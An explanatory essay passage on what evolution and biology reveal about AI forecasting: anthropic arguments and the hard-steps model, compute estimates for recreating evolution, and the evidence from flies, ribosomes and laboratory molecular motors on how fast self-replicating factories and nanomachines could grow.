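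SIA counts only observers who, like us, see an old planet and no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few observers would find that it had taken more than four billion years on their planet, or see no sign of earlier civilisations. SIA therefore seems to favour a moderate difficulty, with intelligence evolving slowly but fairly often. It favours explaining the lack of visible aliens by later obstacles, such as civilisations destroying themselves before they can spread through space.

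Many people will distrust SIA because it settles a question about biology with so little biological evidence. It also has a stranger consequence, which is that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between SIA and SSA. They find that SIA strongly supports the argument from evolution, while the result under SSA depends on details of Earth's history.

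### What crows and octopuses add

Under SSA, an event is useful evidence only if we could have existed without it. Convergent evolution often provides such evidence. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms and nematodes also descend from it. Yet octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they remember, communicate by sight and use tools.

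Crows and their relatives separated from our line about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

This can matter a lot, by the same arithmetic as for echolocation. Suppose that a line of animals with a worm's nervous system normally has a one-in-a-million chance of evolving an octopus's abilities. Our ancestors needed comparable abilities on the way to becoming human, so we would find them in our own line whether or not they evolve easily. But the chance of also finding them in a separate line would be about one in a million, compared with nearly 1 if they evolve easily. Clever octopuses would then favour the easy hypothesis by almost a million to one, as long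 as the two lines didn't both depend on the same piece of luck.

Animal lines that evolved intelligence separately may well share some advantages from a common ancestor. Any change that happened before the lines separated was part of our own ancestry, so we would find it however unlikely it was. Nervous systems are an example, since by Shulman and Bostrom's account they evolved only once. Shared advantages can also go unnoticed. Eyes developed separately in many kinds of animal, but they all depend on a family of proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, both of which the common ancestor already had. The worm from which these lines descend may likewise have had some obscure feature that later made large, clever brains possible.

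If the hard part of evolving intelligence came before the common ancestor, in the chemistry of cells or the first neurons, engineers may be able to skip it. Computers don't need cells, and simple mathematical models of neurons already predict much of what neurons do, though they might be missing something important. Luck after the common ancestor would be more worrying for engineers, because that is when large brains evolved. Animals that evolved intelligence separately are evidence that evolution didn't need much luck in that period, at least to reach their level of intelligence.

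In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possible explanations for these animals. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from the worm. It may instead require a very unlikely step beyond the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and we find it in our ancestry because observers evolve only on planets that have one like it.

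The step from a crow to a human is the hardest to assess. The lack of other living species with human abilities may be weak evidence that these abilities rarely evolve, because humans may have kept other species from developing them. Humans have become the dominant tool users and caused mass extinctions, and no other hominin survives. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planets even if the step is easy. A crow's brain may also work in a way that can't be extended to human reasoning, just as a chess program can beat every human player but can't be turned into a general thinker by making it bigger.

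### Can the timing of events reveal unlikely steps?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is probably rare, since it appeared so late on Earth. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will make it uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years. The time that intelligence typically takes to evolve depends on biology, while the time available depends mostly on the Sun, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar. If intelligence typically evolved in much less than the available time, most civilisations would appear early in their planets' lives, and ours didn't. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so most planets become uninhabitable before it appears.

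His model assumes a few "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated it with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the people who open all five in time. For those people, the two easy locks take about as long as usual, but the three hard ones take about as long as each other. Even a lock that needed a million years on average would take them only 0.2 or 0.3 hours. So we can't tell from the times how hard a hard step was, but they can help us work out how many there were.

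The mathematics is short. A hard step has about the same tiny chance of happening in any year, so the chance of completing n of them in order within time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. Among planets that finish within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

(t / T)ⁿ

and the average time left over is T / (n + 1). If Earth's habitable period is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, t/T is 0.8.

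| Number of hard steps | Average time left over (billion years) | Share of successful planets that finish at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.00000002% |

The 21 percent figure for seven hard steps matches Hanson's calculation. With hundreds of hard steps, we would almost certainly have arrived just before the end of Earth's habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck can't have sped up the evolution of intelligence evenly over the last few billion years.

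The number of steps is quite sensitive to the dates. *A Reassessment Of The "hard-steps" Model For The Evolution Of Intelligent Life* (Cowing, 2025) reproduces estimates that Earth became habitable between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago and will stay so for another 0.5 to 1.5 billion years. The average leftover time matches Earth's with three steps if we use the earliest start and longest future, and with about eight if we use the latest start and shortest future.

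The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step was recent. Suppose there were four and our ancestors had only just completed the last. The other three could have happened at any time in the preceding 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago, is 0.4 percent. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that there was at most one hard step in that period. But one could be enough to stop engineers from building intelligence, because the model sets no limit on how unlikely a single step was.

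It can also miss luck that doesn't affect timing. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet, but only one kind in a billion can evolve into a human brain, and the first kind to appear always prevents the others from evolving. Intelligence would then be extremely rare, yet the dates would look normal on the lucky planets.

### The 2025 reassessment

Carter's argument depends on the assumption that our ancestors could have evolved much earlier. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that complex cells, animals and people each needed conditions that the early Earth didn't provide, and that each evolved fairly soon after those conditions arose. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they describe humans as having evolved "on time", rather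 than early or late.

We may have arrived late because the environment took billions of years to change. If so, most civilisations could appear late even if intelligence evolves reliably, and our lateness would not be evidence that intelligence is rare. The time evolution took would also matter less to engineers, who don't have to wait for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere.

Some supposed hard steps in evolution, such as the origin of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. A step can look unique because it took great luck, as people often assume, but also because the first species to take it kept competitors out, as humans may have done, or because other lines that took it died out and left no trace.

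The reassessment removes the need to assume hard steps, but it does not disprove them. Mills said only that they "may not actually exist", in a remark to Reuters quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*. To show that a step was easy, we would need to find that it happened more than once, or that it followed quickly whenever conditions allowed. The origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a difficult case. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* lists it as a candidate hard step, and it led to the oxygen that animals later needed, so if it was unlikely, the environment that made animals possible was unlikely too.

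*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends Carter's model. It accepts that a changing environment, or a long series of slow changes that each lead predictably to the next, could also explain why we evolved so late. But it favours hard steps partly because they would make aliens rare, which is the simplest explanation of why we see none. This gives the model some support, though civilisations might also be common and stay at home, or be too far away for us to notice.

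Writing before this exchange, Shulman and Bostrom judged that under SSA the evidence for their premise was mixed but perhaps moderately favourable, mainly because of convergent evolution. If Mills and colleagues are right, one of the main points against the premise becomes much weaker.

### What would it cost to repeat evolution?

The version of the argument that relies on genetic algorithms needs a number. The usual calculation is

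total computation = nervous systems alive at once × computation per second in each × time

Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as many as a fruit fly was then thought to have, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm. Both calculations below are for animals with nervous systems and leave out the earlier evolution of cells.

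| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at once | 10²⁵ neurons | 10²¹ worms |
| Computation | 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron | 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm |
| Time | 10⁹ years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds | 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Total | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated a requirement of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. This is the speed a computer would need to finish the whole simulation in a year, not the total amount of computation. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be 10³⁴ FLOP/s, because their least demanding model of a neuron takes about 1 FLOP/s and the simulation runs 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time.

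They compared this with the fastest supercomputer of the time, which ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Computers were then becoming ten times as fast about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³⁴ FLOP/s would take 120 years and reaching 10⁴⁴ almost 190.

Cotra's total is about 3 million billion times the computation that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The worms in Cotra's estimate perform as much computation as that training run in four seconds. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) made a similar comparison for the language model GPT-4. They found it hard to take such large totals seriously when models had already learned so much from so little computation.

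Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to estimate the total from energy. They supposed that living things had used the energy Earth absorbed over a billion years as efficiently as a human brain does, and got at most 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. But the energy figure they quote, 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, gives about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts. The food supply sets a tighter limit. Plants and algae store very roughly 3 × 10²¹ joules a year, and animals can't use more than that for long. If all of it had gone into nervous systems as efficient as ours, they would have performed about 1.5 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP in a billion years. Cotra's figure is less than a thousandth of that, so this limit doesn't rule it out, but is too loose to show whether it is too high or too low.

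### Bodies, environments and shortcuts

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the calculation leaves out the bodies in which nervous systems evolved and the environments those bodies had to survive in. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the computation for two of his examples. Over a billion years, a computer able to run the video game Minecraft would do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and one able to run a simulation of Earth's atmosphere would do about 4 × 10²⁹. Either would add a negligible amount to the calculation's 10⁴¹ FLOP.

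However, each of these covers only one computer. A home computer running Minecraft does up to 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s and renders the world for a single player. Giving each of Cotra's 10²¹ worms its own view in the same detail would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, 50 million times as much as simulating the worms' nervous systems. The computation needed to simulate the environment therefore depends almost entirely on how much detail each animal needs and how much of it the animals can share.

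*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for much more detail. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so an animal's heart, its gut and the weather matter as well as its neurons. At a rate of 1 FLOP per second for each atom, the post's inputs give

10²⁸ atoms per person × 10¹⁰ people × 10⁶ for everything else × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

The post gives 10⁷⁰, which is an arithmetic error. Even 10⁷⁰ could be too low for a faithful simulation, since atoms move and collide far more than once a second. But these estimates assume a full copy of nature, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would be the best environment for evolving intelligence. A programmer could set reasoning problems without simulating digestion. Testing robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but the robots would have to live at natural speed, so evolution might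 again take millions of years.

Engineers could also be much more efficient than evolution in other ways. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the long contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Engineers can also use larger brains, abandon designs that selection would be stuck with, and test ability without waiting a lifetime. Cotra adds that they could use smaller populations and clearer signals of success than survival.

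Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether all this would reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Whether the plan is practical depends on the answer. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP down to 10³⁶, still more than ten billion times the compute used to train Llama 3.1. A reduction of 25 would bring it down to 10¹⁶, which a single B200 chip could do in about four seconds. Neither figure includes the compute needed to simulate the environment.

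The largest saving in practice may come from training on human writing. A language model doesn't need a simulated world to discover arithmetic or farming in, because people have already written about them. But that writing is a product of evolved minds, just as the natural proteins used to make ESM3 were products of evolution. The resources used to train the model therefore don't show what it would take to produce intelligence without drawing on evolved minds.

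### Is evolution an upper limit on the difficulty?

It seems natural to treat the cost of repeating evolution as an upper limit. If all else fails, engineers can do what nature did, and any better method will cost less. This holds only if a second run would probably succeed. On average, the cost of success is

cost of one run / chance that a run succeeds

If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP must be multiplied by a million, to 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the researcher Ege Erdil used Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise and spread to argue that the correction is probably no larger than this. Erdil also argued that no correction may be needed, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, while Hanson's model would put the last hard step about 300 million years ago. But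 300 million years is only an average spacing, so the last hard step could still be the recent one that made us human.

Cotra allowed for about a 10 percent chance that training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take more computation than the evolution anchor suggests. Epoch AI reports that she gave the anchor a weight of only 10 percent in the forecast. The anchor is reasonable as a cautious guess, but it isn't a hard limit like the speed of light. It would be one only if we knew that a run of simulated evolution would probably succeed, that an environment that takes little computation would be enough, and that simulated neurons included everything that mattered about real ones.

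Even then, evolution's success would put an upper limit on the computation needed to produce intelligence, but not on how long engineers will take to do it. A project that needed 10⁴¹ FLOP would be possible in principle but far beyond any computer now in use. Engineers will build a mind soon only if they have a method that needs much less computation than natural selection.

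## What do living things show about machines nobody has built yet?

Forecasters also use organisms as evidence for two kinds of machine that don't exist yet, factories that copy themselves and molecular machines that can build almost anything. Bacteria and flies show that fast self-copying is physically possible, and ribosomes show the same for construction molecule by molecule. But no organism shows that a system able to make computer chips can double in a week, or that molecular machines can assemble diamond the way ribosomes assemble protein.

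### Self-copying machines and acorns

Von Neumann's self-copying machine builds whatever its instructions describe, so it can also make other things. If someone adds instructions for a lathe, the machine makes a lathe each time it copies itself, and so does the copy. This answered the objection that a machine must always be more complicated than anything it makes. But von Neumann assumed that the machine had a supply of ready-made parts around it, so his design leaves out mining, refining and making the parts.

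Von Neumann's theory led to the idea of von Neumann probes, spacecraft that would copy themselves from materials they found in space, according to Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other*. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send such probes to other galaxies, which meant guessing the weight of the replicator, the part that makes the copies on arrival. They assumed that, in the long run, "anything possible in the natural world can also be done under human control", and that machines can take over any task.

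The smallest acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak, which Armstrong and Sandberg describe as a giant factory for more acorns. They settled on a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and arms. But an acorn lands in soil, with water and air around it, takes decades to produce more acorns, and can make only oaks. They accept that an asteroid would be a harder place to grow, but reply that roots already extract minerals in all sorts of places, and that a replicator would also have lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry.

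Armstrong and Sandberg's cautious upper limit for the weight of a replicator is 500 tons, from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas that would have taken 500 years to copy itself. Launch energy grows in proportion to weight. With 30-gram replicators, they need about six hours of the Sun's output to start colonising the reachable universe. With 500-ton replicators, all else equal, they would need more than 11,000 years of that output. That is still short compared with the age of a galaxy, so their broader argument depends less on the acorn example than the six-hour figure in their title does.

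### How fast could factories multiply?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make a prediction about Earth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect AI first to direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, and molecular machines might eventually take over from the robots. They measure speed by doubling time, the time it takes for the number of robots and other working machines to double. If the doubling time is T days and stays the same, a year multiplies the stock by

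2^(365/T)

| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| One year | 2-fold |
| Six weeks | about 400-fold |
| One month | about 4,000-fold |
| One week | 5.0 × 10¹⁵-fold |
| One day | 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹-fold |

A 1,000-tonne factory that doubled every week for a year would weigh more than three times as much as the oceans. Industry could therefore double weekly only for a short time.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the fastest that robots could double in number. They set bacteria aside as perhaps too simple and look for the animals with brains that reproduce fastest. A fruit fly kept at 29 °C becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. Rats, their more conservative example, take about six weeks to double. The researchers conclude that robots might eventually double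 in days or weeks.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar call the rate at which flies double an upper bound. A commenter expected "lower bound" instead, and asked why evolution would have found the fastest possible doubling time. The commenter is right that flies don't show the fastest rate possible, but they also don't show that the machines Davidson and Hadshar have in mind could double as fast, because those machines must be able to rebuild a modern economy and flies can't. Davidson and Hadshar admit that flies may be too weak and too limited, and that nobody can write a program for a fly's brain.

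People are the only animals that have built a modern economy, and even at their fastest, their numbers have taken around 20 years to double. Robots could probably double faster, since much of that time is childhood, and a new robot can start with a copy of another's software.

### What a fly doesn't have to make

Laboratory flies eat yeast, which supplies most of the complicated molecules they need. Other organisms replace the oxygen they use, and a technician moves the flies to a clean vial before their waste builds up. A factory with the same help would receive refined metals and chemicals and have its waste taken away. Dercuano's *Gardening machines* calculates that yogurt bacteria doubling every four hours would fill the observable universe in less than two months if someone could supply enough milk.

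But ready-made food can't fully explain fast growth. Algae need only sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and minerals, and many strains double in 10 to 20 hours. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give this doubling time in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Algae also benefit from being tiny. Consider a flat machine that runs on sunlight and has to collect the energy to build a second one. The time this takes is

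t = ρ × d × e / (η × S)

where ρ is the machine's density, d its thickness, e the energy needed to make a kilogram of it, η the share of sunlight it uses and S the power of the sunlight on each square metre. Suppose the machine is solid diamond made from carbon dioxide, which takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, and that it uses 10 percent of full sunlight. If it is a thousandth of a millimetre thick, it collects enough energy in about 20 minutes. If it is a millimetre thick, it needs about 320 hours of full sun, or two months at five hours a day. Larger machines can spread out thin panels, but they also need frames, motors and wiring.

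The things a fly has to make are also simple. All its cells build with much the same molecules, using the same machinery, whereas an economy that copies itself has to make everything from bearings to computer chips. This is partly why today's machines are far behind organisms in growing and repairing themselves.

### Estimates that don't depend on animals

Davidson and Hadshar use data on American manufacturing, not flies, to estimate how fast robot factories would double at first. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If they had invested all of that value in more of the same, the stock would have taken about two years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI management could cut this time by a factor of two to four.

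They also estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers, each earning $40,000 a year, would do so in five months. They raise this to about a year because new factories are expensive and slow to build. Forethought notes that the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar answer from American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Doubling the number of robots is little use without twice the steel, electricity and machine tools, so he uses a method that von Neumann developed for economies to calculate the fastest rate at which all inputs can grow together, and the mix of industries that allows it. With 2017 production methods and robots doing all the work, output would double about once a year.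 Either construction delays or giving half the output to consumers would lengthen this to somewhat under two years.

Binder's estimate assumes AI that can do all human work, and he says current systems are not close to that. A note introducing an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), contains the objection that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

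Energy limits how much faster growth could be. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all the electricity from the world's panels went into making more panels, their number would take about eight months to double. Faster growth would need better panels or another source of power.

Davidson and Hadshar expect better technology to shorten the doubling time. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Suppose the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every n doublings. Six halvings bring it below a week, and the time this takes is

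n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) ≈ 2n years

Davidson and Hadshar think n is probably between 1 and 5. If n is 1, the stock starts doubling weekly after two years, when it has grown 64-fold. If n is 5, that takes ten years and a billion-fold growth.

Growth may reach the Earth's energy limit before the doubling time falls that far. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,600 times as much energy from the Sun as people use, so if energy use grows in step with the economy, today's whole economy could double fewer than 13 times. If n is 3, the figure Davidson and Hadshar give for the economy overall, the doubling time would have fallen only to about three weeks by then. They still expect it to fall below a day before growth reaches the planet's limits, which is easier if the robots start as a very small part of the economy.

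Production of some robots is already growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates 2025 production at 16,000 humanoids, doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, doubling every eight years. People still run these factories, and humanoid production started from almost nothing. Epoch AI found that wars and similar shocks sped up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, far less than the change from yearly to weekly doubling.

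### From ribosomes to nanofactories

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since 1981 that people could build machinery on the scale of molecules. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cells contain molecular machines that build complicated objects, including more such machines, despite the constant jostling of molecules.
2. Chemists already know reactions that make metals, semiconductors and diamond.
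3. A machine could control where such a reaction happens by holding reactive molecules in the right position.
4. So molecular machines could build a far wider range of products than cells can, including more molecular machines.

Cells are evidence for only the first premise. The others depend on chemistry and on calculations in Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He imagines a desktop factory in which conveyors carry molecules to tiny positioning devices that join them into small parts. Larger devices would then assemble the parts.

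Drexler also expects these factories to be very fast. If a machine's parts keep moving at the same speed, a machine a millionth of the length finishes each movement in a millionth of the time, so it can make a million times as much for its mass. Natural molecular machines are far slower than this rule predicts. If a metre-long arm makes one movement a second, an arm 10 nanometres long should make a hundred million. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes at most 200 steps a second, each about 8 nanometres long. Cells therefore provide no evidence for Drexler's speeds, though that may be because proteins work in water, where thermal motion causes much of their movement.

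| | What cells demonstrate | What Drexler's argument adds |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Water | Conveyors and positioning devices, with no solvent |
| Parts | Flexible, evolved proteins and RNA | Stiff, designed parts |
| Speed | About 20 amino acids a second per ribosome | About a million reactions a second per device |
| Products | Proteins, and materials such as bone and wood that proteins help make | Metals, semiconductors, diamond and more factories |

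### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, thought such machines were impossible. In 2001 he wrote an article in *Scientific American* asking how soon they would appear. Nanotechnology Now lists its subtitle as "The simple answer is never." Smalley argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to all fit around it. He also argued that they would be too sticky, so atoms would bond to them and stay attached.

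*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which Drexler and Smalley debated whether machines could build things molecule by molecule, and whether they would need "fingers" to control each atom. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them, and that the atoms in a molecule are bonded to each other.

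If the machine works like an enzyme, Smalley wrote, it needs water, so it can't make anything that is unstable in water. Living things make no steel, copper, aluminium or silicon crystals, so a machine with the same chemistry couldn't make a radio or a laser. If the machine doesn't use water, it needs a kind of chemistry that nobody has discovered. He also asked how it would find the right enzyme, detect damaged ones and correct errors.

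Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Holding molecules in position would keep them away from the wrong molecules and make them collide repeatedly at the best angle. Chemical groups built into the machine around the reaction could do some of what water does. Computers and spare parts would deal with errors.

Smalley wasn't persuaded. He said that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the right reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't guarantee that they fall in love. All the molecules' atoms have to move in the right way, and he thought only an enzyme-like tool could guide them. He suspected that Drexler's method could perform very few reactions reliably.

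Smalley's claim about water is the weaker part of his case. Chemists carry out many controlled reactions without water, and Chen and Arnold evolved an enzyme to work much better in a solvent that normally makes it far less active. Drexler reported in 2004, in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. But Drexler also had to show that enough reactions would work to build a whole factory, and neither his letters nor the example of enzymes shows this.

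Reliability is a large part of the problem. If each step fails with probability p, the chance of completing N steps without an error is

(1 − p)^N

A ribosome inserts a wrong amino acid about once in 10,000 times, so roughly 97 percent of proteins with 300 amino acids have no mistakes. At the same error rate, a part made of a million atoms, placed one at a time, would practically never be perfect. A 99 percent chance of a perfect part would require no more than one error in 100 million steps. Drexler predicted that his machines would be as reliable as the switches in a computer, which would be good enough, but nobody had built one to measure.

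The New Atlantis (2004) sided with Drexler, writing that no critic had been able to sustain a scientific case against him. That is a reason not to call his machines impossible, but it isn't evidence that they work.

### Is biology only a lower limit?

Ribosomes make proteins, which help make bone and wood. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that proteins could also make tools that handle single atoms, and that these tools could make smaller, stronger ones. Natural selection wouldn't have produced such a tool, because an arm for moving atoms is useless until it is finished.

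This explains why we shouldn't expect to find such arms in nature. It also means that no organism shows they are possible, so the case for them has to come from physics and chemistry.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the forces that fold proteins are tens to hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. They think evolution uses such weak material because small mutations can easily change its shape, a property engineers don't need. But weak forces also help cells correct mistakes, since a badly fitting part soon drifts away, while a misplaced atom in diamond stays where it is.

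Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an artificial blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998, with a diamond or corundum tank that holds gas at 1,000 atmospheres. By his calculations, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. This is good evidence that blood is far from the physical limit for carrying oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares say Freitas's exact design might well fail, and nobody knows how to make the tank.

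A better example is the physicist Richard Feynman's use of DNA in 1959 to argue that people could store far more information in a small space. DNA needs about 50 atoms for each bit. Feynman allowed 100 and calculated that all the world's books would fit in a speck of dust. Engineers have made enormous progress since then, but by the supplement's figures, a modern memory card still stores about 6,000 times less information than Feynman proposed for the same volume. So DNA correctly showed that storage could be improved, but more than sixty years later engineers still haven't matched its density.

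Yudkowsky and Soares's most alarming claim is that molecular machines could double every hour using only sunlight and air. By the formula given earlier, energy doesn't rule this out for a diamond machine up to about three thousandths of a millimetre thick, in full sun. At that rate, a single machine a thousandth of a millimetre across would need about 89 doublings, or less than four days, to cover the Earth in a layer one machine deep. After that the machines would shade each other and growth would slow sharply. The claim is weakest in assuming that someone can build the first machine. They guess that an AI much smarter than people could, because they see it mainly as a problem that thinking can solve.

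### What laboratories have built

In 1999 the Dutch chemist Ben Feringa made a molecule that keeps rotating in one direction when light shines on it, and he shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on molecular machines. In 2022 a team in Munich built a rotary motor out of folded DNA. Driven by an alternating electric field, it turned up to 250 times a minute. The protein motor that makes ATP can turn more than 6,000 times a minute and runs on energy from the cell. Synthetic motors have also begun to do useful work. In 2025 David Leigh's laboratory at the University of Manchester and its collaborators used chemically fuelled motors to make a gel contract.

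Leigh's group made the closest artificial equivalent of a ribosome in 2013. In this machine, a ring moves along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. Adding each one takes around 12 hours, and a ribosome is nearly a million times faster. The ring strips the amino acids from the track as it goes, so the machine can use each track only once.

Physicists have come closer to Drexler's idea of placing atoms by mechanical force. In 2003 a group in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, without water or an enzyme. This shows the principle works for at least one reaction, but the group moved one atom at a time with a large instrument.

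Artificial self-copying still depends on ready-made parts. In 2017 researchers at New York University reported making small DNA rafts that served as templates for more rafts. The rafts almost doubled in number with each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, producing more than seven million copies in 24 cycles, but the researchers had to supply the pieces. In 2021 another American team found that clumps of frog cells could push loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new clumps that did the same. The loose cells came from frog embryos, and the copying died out after a few generations.

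In his 2003 letters, Drexler proposed starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, using them to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then building machines with more control. The DNA motor and Leigh's track belong to the early stages of that plan. No laboratory has yet used one generation of molecular machines to build a more capable one.
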